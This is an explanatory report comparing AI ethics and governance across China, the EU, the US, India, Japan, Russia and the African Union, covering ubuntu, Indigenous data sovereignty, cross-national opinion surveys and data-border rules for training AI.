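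Jiang checked the model against 78 articles classified by hand. It reached an acceptable standard in 73% of the combinations of topic, region, period and discipline, and did particularly badly on recent Chinese social science. The broad pattern is believable, especially since Zhu also found a preference for legislation, but small differences between the regions may be errors. Jiang attributes China's interest in security to Confucianism and its interest in legislation to trust in government, but the counts don't support these explanations over others. For example, Chinese scholars might write about security because the government funds research on it.

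### Does culture explain policy?

Hine and Floridi offer the most developed cultural explanation of AI policy. They compared 16 American documents from the Obama, Trump and early Biden years with four national and 28 local ones from China. They connect American faith in free markets with a long national pride in technology and with the Protestant ethic, Max Weber's term for a religious respect for hard work and individual success. In China, they argue, the government sets out a vision of harmony and expects others to follow it, as a father would in a traditional family.

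Hine and Floridi's own evidence shows the limits of explaining policy by cultural heritage. American policy changed considerably between 2016 and 2021. The Trump administration used far fewer ethical terms than Obama's, and Biden's brought many of the themes back. The country's Protestant heritage stayed the same throughout, so it cannot explain these changes, which are easily explained by elections. They also admit that China's ambition to lead the world in AI doesn't fit a philosophy they describe as inward-looking.

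Hine and Floridi found more than 400 substantial similarities between the Chinese local plans and a national plan from 2017, and some local governments had copied whole passages. They suspect that officials were partly demonstrating loyalty to the Party. Calling that loyalty Confucian too would explain very little, because the label would fit both sincere belief and mere compliance.

Comparing countries with a similar heritage is a better test. Fung and Etienne point out that Japan also has Buddhist and Confucian traditions, yet surveys find low trust in government there. Fung and Etienne partly attribute Western fears of AI to cyberpunk films, in which rebels fight governments that control people through technology. But Japan produced *Akira*, one of the most influential of these films, and remains fairly optimistic about AI. Taiwan and South Korea also have a strong Confucian heritage,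 and both are democracies whose courts can rule against the state, so Confucian tradition is compatible with limits on government power.

Chinese culture has also changed as governments have changed. The reformers of the May Fourth Movement of 1919 rejected Confucian values in favour of "Mr. Science" and "Mr. Democracy", and Mao's Cultural Revolution attacked those values again. Later leaders revived harmony as part of the national identity. When officials appeal to Confucian harmony in a document, they are therefore invoking a culture that earlier policy helped shape.

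In *Cultural Differences as Excuses?*, Pak-Hang Wong warns that people with bad intentions can use culture to avoid ethical demands. They may claim that the local culture lacks a value, such as privacy, or that it holds a conflicting one, such as approval of state intervention. Robin Li's remark about Chinese users is almost exactly the first kind of claim. The angry reaction to it and the prominence of privacy in Zhu's review both suggest that Li was wrong.

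*Global Governance of AI, Cultural Values, and Human Rights* notes that critics have long argued that the supposedly universal list of human rights ignores local values, so appealing to human rights does not remove the problem. Carnegie Council's *The Validity of a Cultural Approach to Human Rights* (1996), from an earlier debate about East Asia, suggests a way to narrow the disagreement. No government openly rejects all human rights, and there is broad agreement on a core that includes freedom from slavery and arbitrary killing. Beyond that core, cultures often recognise the same rights but rank them differently.

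This makes some cultural arguments more credible than others. Chinese and German hospitals might reasonably differ on how much to tell a patient's family. Culture is a much weaker defence of using AI to pick out Uyghurs for detention, which Hine and Floridi say respect for differing values cannot justify. Ordinary police use of face recognition falls in between. Chinese people may accept it, as Fung and Etienne believe, but Chinese scholars' silence on the subject is poor evidence of consent because critics of the state have reason to keep quiet.

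## How do other countries' approaches to technology ethics differ?

Governments outside China mostly endorse the same principles, such as fairness, transparency and accountability, but they disagree about whether to make companies follow them. The EU legally requires companies to do so. The United States, India and Japan have relied mainly on existing laws and voluntary conduct, although India's government now wants an AI law. The deeper disagreements about ethics come from outside government, for example from scholars of the southern African idea of ubuntu and from Indigenous peoples who claim authority over their own data.

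| | Main aim | Who enforces it | What changes for a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Safety and fundamental rights | National authorities and the EU's AI Office | Some uses are illegal, and high-risk systems will face strict requirements |
| United States (federal) | Innovation, leadership in AI and free speech | Existing agencies and the courts | Few duties specific to AI, unless it sells to the government |
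| India | Growth that reaches poorer people | Regulators for each sector | Existing law applies, with new rules on AI-generated content |
| Japan | Economic development | The government advises but cannot fine | It must cooperate with official measures |
| Russia | Trust in AI, and "traditional values" | Signatories of a code, and the state for content | The code is voluntary, but content laws are not |
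| African Union | Development suited to Africa | Member states | Nothing until its own country acts |

### The divide within the West

Smuha points out in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that the EU chose binding rules when most governments were issuing ethics guidelines. The European Commission's *Article 1* sets out the aims of the EU's AI Act, which include supporting innovation and protecting health, safety, democracy and the rule of law from harmful AI.

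*Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) traces the unusual design of the EU's AI Act to a political fight. Officials began with a product-safety law like those for toys and lifts. The European Parliament then added protections for fundamental rights, against pressure from the Commission. The act therefore treats AI both as a product that may be faulty and as a source of power that people may abuse. It bans certain uses, such as social scoring, and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as hiring. It does not cover military or national security uses, where the state's power over people is often greatest.

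In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products. The amending law has been in force since 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. In its statement on the law, *Artificial Intelligence*, the EU Council presents the delay as a step towards a more competitive Europe. The law also bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, effective from December 2026. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, notes in *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted* that the act still matches rules to risks.

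The American government fears instead that regulation will make the country lose its lead in AI. A White House action plan of July 2025 treated AI as a matter of national competitiveness, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) asked Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI, and to rely on existing regulators and industry-led standards. It also asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", though states would keep their general laws against fraud and harm to children. A presidential order of June 2026 on advanced models states that it creates no mandatory licensing, according to Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*.

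From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require companies to manage the risks of software that ranks job applicants, check its training data and make sure a person can oversee it before selling it there. No federal AI law in the United States requires any of this. An American applicant who suspects discrimination can sue under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, but first she has to find out that software rejected her. She can expect less help from federal agencies than before, because in April 2025 President Trump told them to give low priority to cases that rest on unequal results without proof of intent. European applicants can also sue under older discrimination laws, and the AI Act adds a check before the software is sold.

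Free speech has a larger place in American policy than in European policy. The White House wants Congress to stop the federal government from pressing AI companies to change content for partisan reasons. Yet a July 2025 order, published in the Federal Register, allows federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and free of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Officials decide which ideas count as dogma, but a company that ignores the order loses only its government sales, so the order puts much less pressure on companies than China's content rules do.

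### India: fairness as access

The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), written by a committee that the IT ministry appointed, set out seven principles called sutras, a Sanskrit word for short rules. The committee adapted them from a report on AI in finance written for India's central bank. Most are familiar, such as accountability and "people first". The unusual one is "innovation over restraint", which puts responsible innovation ahead of caution when other things are equal.

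The committee counts protection from discrimination as part of fairness, but it gives at least as much attention to who can use AI at all. An app that diagnoses crop disease can treat all its users equally and still be useless to a farmer who cannot read or who speaks only Santali. The committee therefore wants voice services in many languages, and AI built on the public identity and payment systems that hundreds of millions of Indians already use. The government also offers start-ups and researchers more than 38,000 AI chips at subsidised prices. Its public dataset collection grew from 1,500 datasets in August 2025 to more than 9,500 by February 2026, according to the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026). These figures don't measure whether poor farmers are better off.

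The committee also wanted India to assess risks from its own experience. One of its examples was that AI used to read medical scans could reveal the sex of a foetus and help parents abort girls, a risk unlikely to come first on a European list. India has outlawed prenatal sex tests since the 1990s, and the committee recommended checking whether the law covers AI.

The committee left enforcement to each sector's regulator because it thought existing laws could deal with most harms. For example, the telecoms regulator issued draft guidelines on responsible AI in October 2026 (Rai, 2026, *TRAI & AI*). The government's Press Information Bureau concedes that voluntary frameworks "lack legal enforceability". India has made some rules binding, and in 2026 it gave platforms less time to remove unlawful AI-generated content.

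The committee decided against a separate AI law "given the current assessment of risks", but that assessment changed within a year. By April 2026 a new government body was preparing to call for a single legal framework for AI companies (Aryan, *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*, 2026). In October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the risks had crossed a "threshold" that required a law (Hindustan Times, *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law*, 2026). He had promised a consultation paper within a month, but it had not appeared by 6 December, and the ministry blamed the delay on developments in advanced AI models (Hindustan Times, *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*, 2026).

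*From Guidelines to Law* (Pattanaik, 2026) argues that the new law should hold the state to the same standard as business. That would be a real change, since India's privacy act lets the government exempt its own agencies. It would matter most to poor Indians, whom the guidelines are meant to include, because they depend on the state for food rations and pensions, and a faulty system can cut them off.

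### Japan: a law without penalties

Japan seemed to be heading towards strict regulation in early 2024, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Japan's AI Promotion Act*. The law parliament passed in May 2025 is very different. The government's summary, Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development*, describes the aim as making Japan the "friendliest country" in which to develop and use AI.

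Japan's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (Japanese Law Translation, 2025) is mostly about what the government will do. The government has to support research, share computing facilities and train people. A headquarters led by the prime minister, with every other minister as a member, draws up a national plan. Under Article 7, businesses "must cooperate" with official measures, and Article 8 asks citizens to take more interest in AI. The act contains no fines or bans. If AI harms people's rights, the government has to study the case and then give guidance or advice under Article 16.

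A company that ignores the advice may still break other laws, such as those on privacy or copyright. Japanese ministries also have a long tradition of informal guidance, which companies usually follow because they will need the ministry's goodwill later. A foreign AI company with few staff in Japan has less reason to care about that goodwill. In October 2025 the government asked OpenAI not to infringe copyright after its video generator, Sora 2, produced clips resembling well-known anime characters. OpenAI had already promised copyright owners more control, so it is unclear how much the request achieved.

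Article 13 of Japan's act requires the government to write its guidelines in line with international norms, and Article 17 requires it to help shape those norms. The act doesn't appeal to any distinctively Japanese ethics. This approach makes sense for a country whose companies sell abroad. It also leaves Japan free to tighten its rules later, and the government must review the act as conditions change.

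### Russia: an industry code and official values

Russian companies and research bodies, including the state-controlled bank Sber and the search company Yandex, signed a code of AI ethics in October 2021. Hundreds of organisations have joined since. Signatories promise to respect human autonomy, avoid discrimination, assess risks and tell people when they are talking to a machine. The code covers only civilian AI. Signatories may appoint an ethics officer, and a commission of signatories oversees the code, but no one can fine a company for breaking it.

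Little in the code is specifically Russian. The appeal to national values comes from the state, and grew much stronger after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In November 2022 President Putin signed a decree listing Russia's "traditional spiritual and moral values". They include human rights and mercy, but also patriotism, strong families, historical memory and the priority of the spiritual over the material. A year later, Putin told an AI conference in Moscow that some Western models ignored or "cancelled" Russian culture, and that letting them dominate in Russia would be dangerous.

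Putin's complaint has some basis. Models trained mainly on English text do contain less information about other cultures, and people in India and Africa make the same criticism. But the Russian state also uses traditional values to justify restrictions on speech. Since December 2022 it has banned "propaganda" for same-sex relationships to people of any age, so a chatbot that reassures a gay teenager could get its owner into trouble. A March 2022 law also punishes "false information" about the army. Russian developers therefore have far more reason to worry about their chatbots' answers on these subjects than about the ethics code, even though the code's promises on autonomy and discrimination would seem to protect that teenager.

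### The African Union: development first

The African Union, which has 55 member states, adopted a continental AI strategy for 2025 to 2030 in July 2024. The strategy calls for an approach centred on Africa and focused on development. Much of it concerns what African countries lack, including computing power, skilled people and data in African languages. It also covers the risks of bias, job losses and dependence on foreign technology.

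European regulators typically see an ethical failure as a system that treats someone unfairly. The African Union's strategy gives equal weight to systems that never arrive or don't work, such as a health chatbot that cannot understand Hausa, a language with tens of millions of speakers. India's guidelines do too, but India has a government that can pay for chips and order regulators to act. The African Union can do neither on this scale, so its strategy depends on member states to pass laws and find money. Some already had AI strategies of their own in 2024, but many had no data protection authority capable of checking an AI system.

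The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights of 1981 gives rights to whole peoples as well as individuals, and lists the duties individuals owe to their families and communities. This makes it a more distinctive source in African law than the strategy, which doesn't set out a new moral theory.

### Ubuntu and the wrong of exclusion

Ubuntu is an ethical idea from southern Africa, often summed up in a Zulu saying that a person is a person through other people. The computer scientist Sabelo Mhlambi applied it to AI in *From Rationality to Relationality*, a 2020 paper for Harvard's Carr Center.

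Mhlambi begins by asking what makes someone a person. In much of Western philosophy, the answer has been reason, which an individual can have without others, and early AI researchers set out to reproduce it in machines. Europeans also used this standard to exclude people, describing women and colonised peoples as less rational and so as less than full persons. In Ubuntu, people instead become persons through relationships, by taking part in a community that recognises them and that they help to sustain.

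On this view, exclusion damages a person's ties to their community as well as depriving them of a benefit. Suppose a lender in a South African township uses an app that refuses a woman credit for her shop. The app predicted her risk accurately and used no forbidden information, and the lender explained the decision. A lawyer checking her individual rights may find nothing wrong. But the app also refuses most of her neighbours, because people in poor areas default more often. Shops close, the savings club loses members, and the area becomes a worse risk the next year. The woman has lost part of her place in the community, which no longer has what she contributed. Mhlambi would also ask who designed the app and why the people it assesses had no part in designing it.

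The argument is right that there is a gap, since no single refusal causes the decline and nobody has a claim against it, but it is less clear that rights cannot cover it. Discrimination law in many countries covers rules that put a whole group at a disadvantage, and the EU's AI Act requires some users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on groups. However, these laws protect only certain groups, which usually don't include poor neighbourhoods.

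A more serious objection is that if people owe their personhood to the community, the community could deny it to those who don't fit in, such as a gay man or a woman who leaves her husband. African philosophers have argued about this for decades. Ifeanyi Menkiti held that people achieve personhood through social life and can fail to achieve it. Kwame Gyekye replied that communities shape people without wholly making them, so individuals keep rights that the community must respect. Mhlambi's argument works better with Gyekye's version, because it needs only the claim that relationships are an important part of a person's life. That claim is enough to make the lender's app a moral problem.

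South Africa's Constitutional Court has used ubuntu in a similar way. When it abolished the death penalty in 1995, several judges cited ubuntu in support of the right to life and dignity, even for murderers, which strengthened individual rights against the state. Ubuntu was less helpful for setting exact rules, and the same is true for AI. A lender following ubuntu would consider the whole township, but would still have to decide how many risky loans to make.

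### Data that belongs to a community

In 1990 researchers from Arizona State University began taking blood from members of the Havasupai, a Native American people who live in the Grand Canyon. Many donors believed the blood was for diabetes research. Scientists later used it to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration, and the migration research contradicted the tribe's account of its origins. After a lawsuit, the university returned the samples in 2010 and paid $700,000. Removing the donors' names would not have prevented the harm, because the findings were about the Havasupai as a people.

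Cases like this led Indigenous scholars and activists to demand control over data about their communities. In 2019 an international network, the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, published the CARE principles: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The network wrote them in response to FAIR, an earlier set of principles for making scientific data easy to find, access, combine and reuse. Scientists could follow FAIR fully with a dataset of Havasupai genomes and still mistreat the Havasupai.

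Authority to control is the most demanding of the four. It means a community can decide who collects data about its people, lands and culture, and for what purpose, even if individual members have consented. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, shows how this can work. In 2018 it gathered more than 300 hours of recordings in ten days by asking Māori speakers to read phrases aloud. It used the recordings to build speech recognition for the Māori language, and shares the data only for uses it judges to benefit Māori.

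Indigenous data sovereignty is a different claim from a state's data sovereignty. In *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of research on AI sovereignty, Tran (2026) notes that states, Indigenous communities and social movements all use the word "sovereignty" for different projects, and that national data repositories can exclude minority knowledge. A localisation law could keep every Māori recording in New Zealand and still let officials in Wellington decide how the recordings are used. Peoples whose governments once took their land or punished children for speaking their language may want protection from the state most of all.

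The CARE principles have two practical weaknesses. First, it can be unclear who speaks for a community. A tribal council may have a clear mandate, but many Indigenous people live in cities, belong to several groups or disagree with their leaders. National governments face the same problem and are still treated as having authority. Second, the principles are hard to enforce. OpenAI reports that it trained Whisper, a speech model released in 2022, on more than 1,000 hours of Māori audio from the web, and the principles gave Māori no legal power to stop it. They work best where a research funder, museum or university requires people to follow them as a condition of access.

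### Whose values are in the documents?

One could argue that most of these national approaches are copies. The OECD adopted its AI principles in May 2019, and a month later the G20, whose members include the United States, the EU, Japan, India, Russia, China and South Africa, endorsed principles drawn from them. UNESCO's Recommendation later spread similar language to many more countries. Chun and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act also takes its definition of an AI system from the OECD.

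The sceptic is largely right about the lists, but they don't settle what to do when two principles conflict. Suppose an AI system diagnoses lung disease in village clinics more accurately than the nurses can, but nobody can explain its mistakes. Every list includes both better health and transparency. India's preference for innovation would favour using the system and watching for errors. Once its delayed rules apply, the EU would require the developer to document and test the system first. This contrast has limits, because India's rule covers only "responsible" innovation and applies only when other things are equal, which is rare.

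Another objection is that governments choose which values to call national. The clearest evidence comes from the United States, where President Biden wanted AI to advance equity and avoid unlawful discrimination. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* calls Trump's view "the inverse" because he described the same focus on equity as toxic. Americans' values did not reverse in a single election. In Russia, a president listed the nation's values by decree, and opponents had no safe way to dispute the list.

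The objection applies to the EU too. Tran cites research finding that European policy statements mix appeals to European values with economic and geopolitical goals, and leave open who decides when those values conflict. But the EU is also the best counterexample, because its Charter of Fundamental Rights binds the institutions that write its AI policy and can be changed only if every member state agrees. Although the 2026 amendments could postpone the duties on companies that sell hiring software, they could not remove an applicant's right to equal treatment.

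Tran warns that a strategy can use ethical language without letting the people it affects influence decisions. The people who supplied Te Hiku Media's data could have refused to take part, so by that standard its recordings are better evidence of Māori values than most of these documents are of their nations' values.

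## Do people in different countries want different things from technology?

People in different countries give different answers when researchers ask what they want from technology. On average, respondents in China are much keener on AI and facial recognition than Americans or Germans. But opinions also vary within every country, and part of the gap probably comes from income, state media and fear of speaking openly. MERICS's *What do young Chinese think about social credit?* (2020) notes that observers often assume Chinese people care less about surveillance and privacy, and that it is hard to find out whether this is true.

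### Whom should a self-driving car save?

In June 2016 researchers launched an online game called the Moral Machine. It asked visitors which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill, such as three elderly pedestrians crossing against the signal or three passengers, one of them a boy. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.6 million of these choices from 233 countries and territories. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the victims' number, age, sex and social status, so that the researchers could estimate the effect of each.

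Worldwide, the strongest preferences were for saving people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. A young character's chance of survival was 49 percentage points higher than an old one's, so visitors saved the young about three times in four.

The researchers then grouped 130 countries by how similar their people's choices were, and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with a history of French rule. The preference for saving the young was weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern one.

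These clusters can make the differences look deeper than they are. Awad and colleagues rescaled each preference by how much countries varied on it, so a small disagreement can look as big as a large one on their chart. The clusters differ mainly in how strongly people hold preferences they share. They link the Eastern result to collectivist cultures' respect for older people. That may be right, but this respect can't be specifically Confucian if people in Pakistan and Saudi Arabia share it.

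Other differences correlate with wealth and institutions. People in poorer countries with a weaker rule of law were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally, presumably because they see more people break rules without punishment. People in more unequal countries favoured high-status characters more strongly. These preferences might change within a generation if a country's economy or institutions changed.

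The players were volunteers with internet access, as Inside Science pointed out, and were not chosen to represent their countries. The analysis places one country based on 101 people and another based on more than 448,000. Almost 493,000 players also answered questions about themselves. Their age, sex, income, education, politics and religion made little difference to their choices, and none of these reversed a preference. This makes the skewed sample less worrying, though it doesn't show how people who never visited the site would have chosen.

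### Control or connection

Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, asked what kind of relationship people would ideally have with AI. They analysed online answers from 116 people in China, 127 Americans of European descent and 105 African Americans. Each person read about one imaginary system, such as an AI that manages a home or protects wildlife, and rated from 1 to 5 how important it was to control it and to feel connected to it.

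| | Chinese | African Americans | European Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control (average) | 3.72 | 4.08 | 4.21 |
| Importance of connection (average) | 3.81 | 3.13 | 2.61 |
| Want AI to have autonomy | 76% | 48% | 28% |
| Want AI to have feelings and emotions | 82% | 44% | 24% |

The results give some support to Song Bing's claim that Chinese people are more relaxed about powerful AI. But the Chinese respondents still thought control was important, and rated it only half a point lower than European Americans did. The group people belonged to explained only 5% of the variation in their answers about control, compared with 17% for connection and 33% for a combined score of how active and independent they wanted AI to be.

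If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly picked European American would value control more than a randomly picked Chinese respondent about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. The Chinese respondent would rate connection higher about 79% of the time. The two American groups also differed clearly on connection, which counts against treating Americans as having a single view of AI.

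The samples were small and not well matched. The Chinese respondents were younger and better off than the Americans, and 70% of them were men. About a third of the people recruited in China failed the attention checks, compared with a tenth of the European Americans. The differences remained when Ge and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, income and familiarity with AI, and when they included the people who had failed the checks. The researchers don't know whether people who say they want an AI with feelings would like using one.

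### Social credit and facial recognition

China's social credit systems rate people and companies for trustworthiness. Kostka (2019) found surprisingly high approval of these systems in *China's social credit systems and public opinion*, especially among richer, better-educated and urban people. The early 2018 survey covered 2,209 people chosen to match China's internet users in age, sex and region. According to MERICS's *China's social credit systems are highly popular*, 80% approved, 19% were neutral and 1% disapproved.

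It is less clear which kind of scheme the respondents had in mind. More than 80% used a commercial one, most often Sesame Credit, which offers people with good scores benefits such as rentals without a deposit. Only 7% knew they were part of a local government's scheme, and even in places that had one, only 11% were aware of it. Their approval is therefore better evidence of attitudes towards a popular commercial service than towards a state rating system.

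*Between security and convenience* (Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel, 2021) compares attitudes to facial recognition in four countries. It uses an online survey from August and September 2019 of 6,099 people who had heard of the technology, with at least 1,400 in each country.

| Share of respondents who | China | Germany | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept facial recognition in general | 67% | 38% | 50% | 48% |
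| Oppose it in general | 9% | 31% | 22% | 25% |
| Accept it if central government manages it | 60% | 37% | 47% | 35% |
| Accept it if a private company manages it | 17% | 15% | 20% | 30% |

The gap between China and Germany is large, at 29 points, but within China, acceptance was 43 points higher when the government managed the system than when a company did. Chinese respondents were about as wary of companies as Germans were, and much warier than Americans. This matches China's rules, which restrict companies far more than the state, although the rules and opinions may have shaped each other.

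Regions of the same country differed much less than countries did. Acceptance was 70% in eastern China and 63% in the west. In Germany it was 40% in the formerly communist east and 37% in the west, a gap that may be due to chance because only 172 respondents were from the east. Individuals within each country differed more. A third of the Chinese respondents did not say they accepted the technology, and more than a third of the Germans said they did.

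People in China can accept facial recognition and still worry about it. Sixth Tone's *User Concerns Over Facial Recognition High, China Survey Says* reports that 80% of 6,152 people surveyed by a Chinese newspaper's think tank feared that poor security would leak their personal information. Kostka and colleagues cite what is probably the same survey, in which 83% wanted more control over their data and 75% wanted the option of identifying themselves in a traditional way. In later interviews, described in Biometric Update's *Study finds factors behind a society’s acceptance of biometric surveillance*, the researchers were surprised by how much people in China stressed privacy. Many sounded resigned, which a survey can easily record as acceptance, and one said that the information had already leaked before facial recognition arrived.

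### Trust in AI since 2025

More recent surveys cover AI in general. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review by the Stanford University institute HAI, brings several of them together. The polling company Ipsos questioned 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries a few months earlier.

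| | China | India | North America and Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees who regularly use AI at work (Melbourne) | Over 80% | Over 80% | About half in most countries |
| Trust in AI at work (Melbourne) | High | High | 40–48% in most countries |
| Feelings about AI products (Ipsos) | Among the most excited, under half nervous | Nervousness up 14 points in a year, the sharpest rise anywhere | Generally less excited and more nervous |
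| Effect on jobs (Ipsos) | More hopeful than most | Over 60% expect AI to create more jobs than it destroys | 67% of Americans expect it to destroy more |

In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of respondents in China thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so opinions may have changed.

People in different countries agree more on regulation. In the Melbourne study, 70% of people worldwide thought AI needed regulating and 46% were willing to trust it, according to The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*. People differ more on whether their own government will regulate it well. Stanford HAI reports that a global average of 54% trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, ranging from 31% in the United States to 81% in Singapore.

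Pew Research Center asked a similar question in 25 countries in 2025, and 44% of Americans expressed at least some trust, Futurism reports. The two American results from the same year differ by 13 points, which shows how much depends on the wording and the sample, so small gaps between countries mean little. Pew did not survey people in China, but it asked people elsewhere whether they trusted China to regulate AI. In the median country, 27% did, compared with 37% who trusted the United States and 53% who trusted the EU.

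### What could explain the gaps besides culture?

One cultural explanation is that some peoples tolerate uncertainty better than others. *Whose Values Are AI Models Aligning With?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a review by Chinese psychologists, describes Chinese and Nordic cultures as relaxed about uncertainty and German and Japanese cultures as keen on rules and stability. If this determined attitudes to AI, Swedes should feel much as Chinese people do, but Ipsos found Europeans generally less excited and more nervous about AI than Chinese people.

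People's experience of technology's benefits fits the pattern better than religion or political system does. China shares its high use of AI at work with India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which differ widely in both. In fast-growing economies, many people have seen new technology arrive together with higher incomes. Social credit also helped with problems in China, where food scandals and online fraud were common and many households found it hard to borrow.

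Part of this pattern arises because online surveys in poorer countries reach too many young, urban and educated people. In the Melbourne study, the differences between countries held after adjustment for age and education, but such adjustments can't add people who are not online. The enthusiastic Indian office workers in that study are not typical of Indians. When Pew interviewed Indians face to face, only 14% had heard a lot about AI, compared with about half of adults in Germany, France and Japan.

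#### State media

Xu, Kostka and Cao (2022) tested whether approval of social credit in China depends on what people know (*Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China*). In an experiment with 750 students in three regions, they told some how the state could use social credit for repression. Support fell by 12%, according to a summary by SCCEI, a Stanford research centre (*Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*). Telling students how the system maintained social order did not raise support, perhaps because they had heard it many times.

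Few Chinese people hear criticism of the social credit system. Only 2.8% of 650 state media reports on it included anything negative. In a separate survey of 2,028 internet users, those who had learned about the system from state media supported it more. People who follow state media may trust the government more to begin with, so the experiment, though it involved only students, is better evidence that information changes opinions. *Protecting society from itself* (Steinhardt and Göbel, 2026), a study of Chinese social media, found that the state had some success presenting the system as protection for a society without norms.

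#### Fear of answering honestly

Researchers can use a list experiment to reduce people's fear of answering honestly. They give half the respondents three harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half get the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the Communist Party". If the first group agrees with 1.6 statements on average and the second with 2.2, about 60% must agree with the sensitive one, though nobody has revealed their own view of it.

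*Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* reports that more than 90% of respondents supported the CCP when asked directly, but only 50–70% did in list experiments. Even the lower figures may be too high, since some people fear surveillance whatever the method. According to USC Dornsife, direct questions overstate support by up to 28.5 points. Nicholson and Huang's *Making the List* also found exaggeration, but confirmed that a majority trusts the central government.

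These experiments asked about politics, and a question about facial recognition is surely less frightening than one about the party. If people exaggerated their acceptance of facial recognition just as much, China's 67% would fall to about 38%, the same as Germany's. The true figure is probably somewhere in between. Good Authority, a political science site, published an argument that the social credit survey answers were honest because interviews produced similar ones. This is weak evidence, since people afraid to answer a survey honestly may be just as afraid to be honest with an interviewer.

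Fear could also distort comparisons within China. Richer people might approve of social credit more because they benefit more from it, or they might only say they do because they have more to lose. Lü and Yang use data on political trust to show how hard it is to predict the direction of such a bias.

### Can a government cite these surveys?

A government can reasonably cite surveys like these to show that many of its people welcome a technology. China's leaders would probably be right to say that facial recognition is more popular in their country than in Germany, although the gap may be smaller than it looks. The same figures would not justify compulsory face scans, because most people in the Chinese survey wanted an alternative. A majority of internet users also cannot represent the views of Uyghurs, who face some of the heaviest surveillance. Approval that falls when people learn what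 a system can do is weak evidence that the system expresses national values.

The claim that people want their data kept in their own country has even less support, since most participants in the seven-country experiment cared little where it went. Democratic governments also don't always follow public opinion. The White House wants Congress to override some state AI laws, but Stanford HAI reports that 41% of Americans think federal regulation of AI will not go far enough and only 27% fear it will go too far.

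Surveys can help a government predict which rules will be unpopular, but they can't settle what is right, and sometimes a government has good reason to ignore what people prefer. Germany's official ethics commission on automated driving ruled out choosing victims by age, although sparing the young was one of the strongest preferences in the Moral Machine data. Players also tended to save executives over homeless people, and few people would want a car to act on that preference.

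It also matters whether people can contradict a government that claims to speak for them. An American pollster can publish figures showing that the public disagrees with the White House. When China removed the limit on presidential terms in 2018, Nicholson and Huang had to hide the question in a list to learn people's real opinions, and found no evidence that a majority supported the change.

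## How do data borders affect the building and use of AI?

Data borders make it hard to pool medical, financial and other private records for training AI, but they have little effect on the public web text used to train most language models. They also limit which AI services people may use, because a chatbot run from abroad sends its users' data out of the country. National content rules have a clearer effect on the models themselves. Chinese models refuse to answer many questions about Chinese politics or give slanted answers, and much of that behaviour remains when people run the models on their own computers.

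### Pooling records for training

Suppose hospitals in Shanghai, Munich and Boston want to train one model on their patients' records. The Shanghai hospital needs a security assessment before it can send abroad identifiable records of 10,000 or more patients, or let engineers in Munich open them remotely. The Munich hospital can send records abroad under a standard contract, but only if it can show that foreign authorities won't undermine the contract, which is especially hard to show when the records are going to China. The American rule on sensitive data lets the Boston hospital send records to Munich, but puts conditions on giving a Chinese partner access to health data on more than 10,000 patients.

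The hospitals could instead use federated learning. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the changes in the model's numerical settings to a central computer, which averages them. The records stay in the hospital, but the changes can sometimes reveal details about patients. A finished model may also have memorised some records. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A regulator could therefore treat the model itself as personal data when it crosses a border.

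Public web text raises fewer of these problems. A developer in California can generally collect Chinese web pages without applying for a Chinese export permit.

### How China screens training text

China's 2023 rules on generative AI make developers responsible for the lawfulness of their training data. The 2024 technical document that set tests for chatbots' answers also explains how to check their training text for the same 31 kinds of risk. Developers must sample each source before collecting from it, and exclude the source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. After collection, people must check at least 4,000 items chosen at random from the full dataset, and at least 96% of those items must be acceptable.

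The CAC checks whether companies comply. Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* quotes the CAC's report on a 2025 campaign, during which the developer BaiChuan stopped using "questionable data sources" and set strict standards for collecting web pages. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services and 306 apps had completed the registration China requires before a public launch, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

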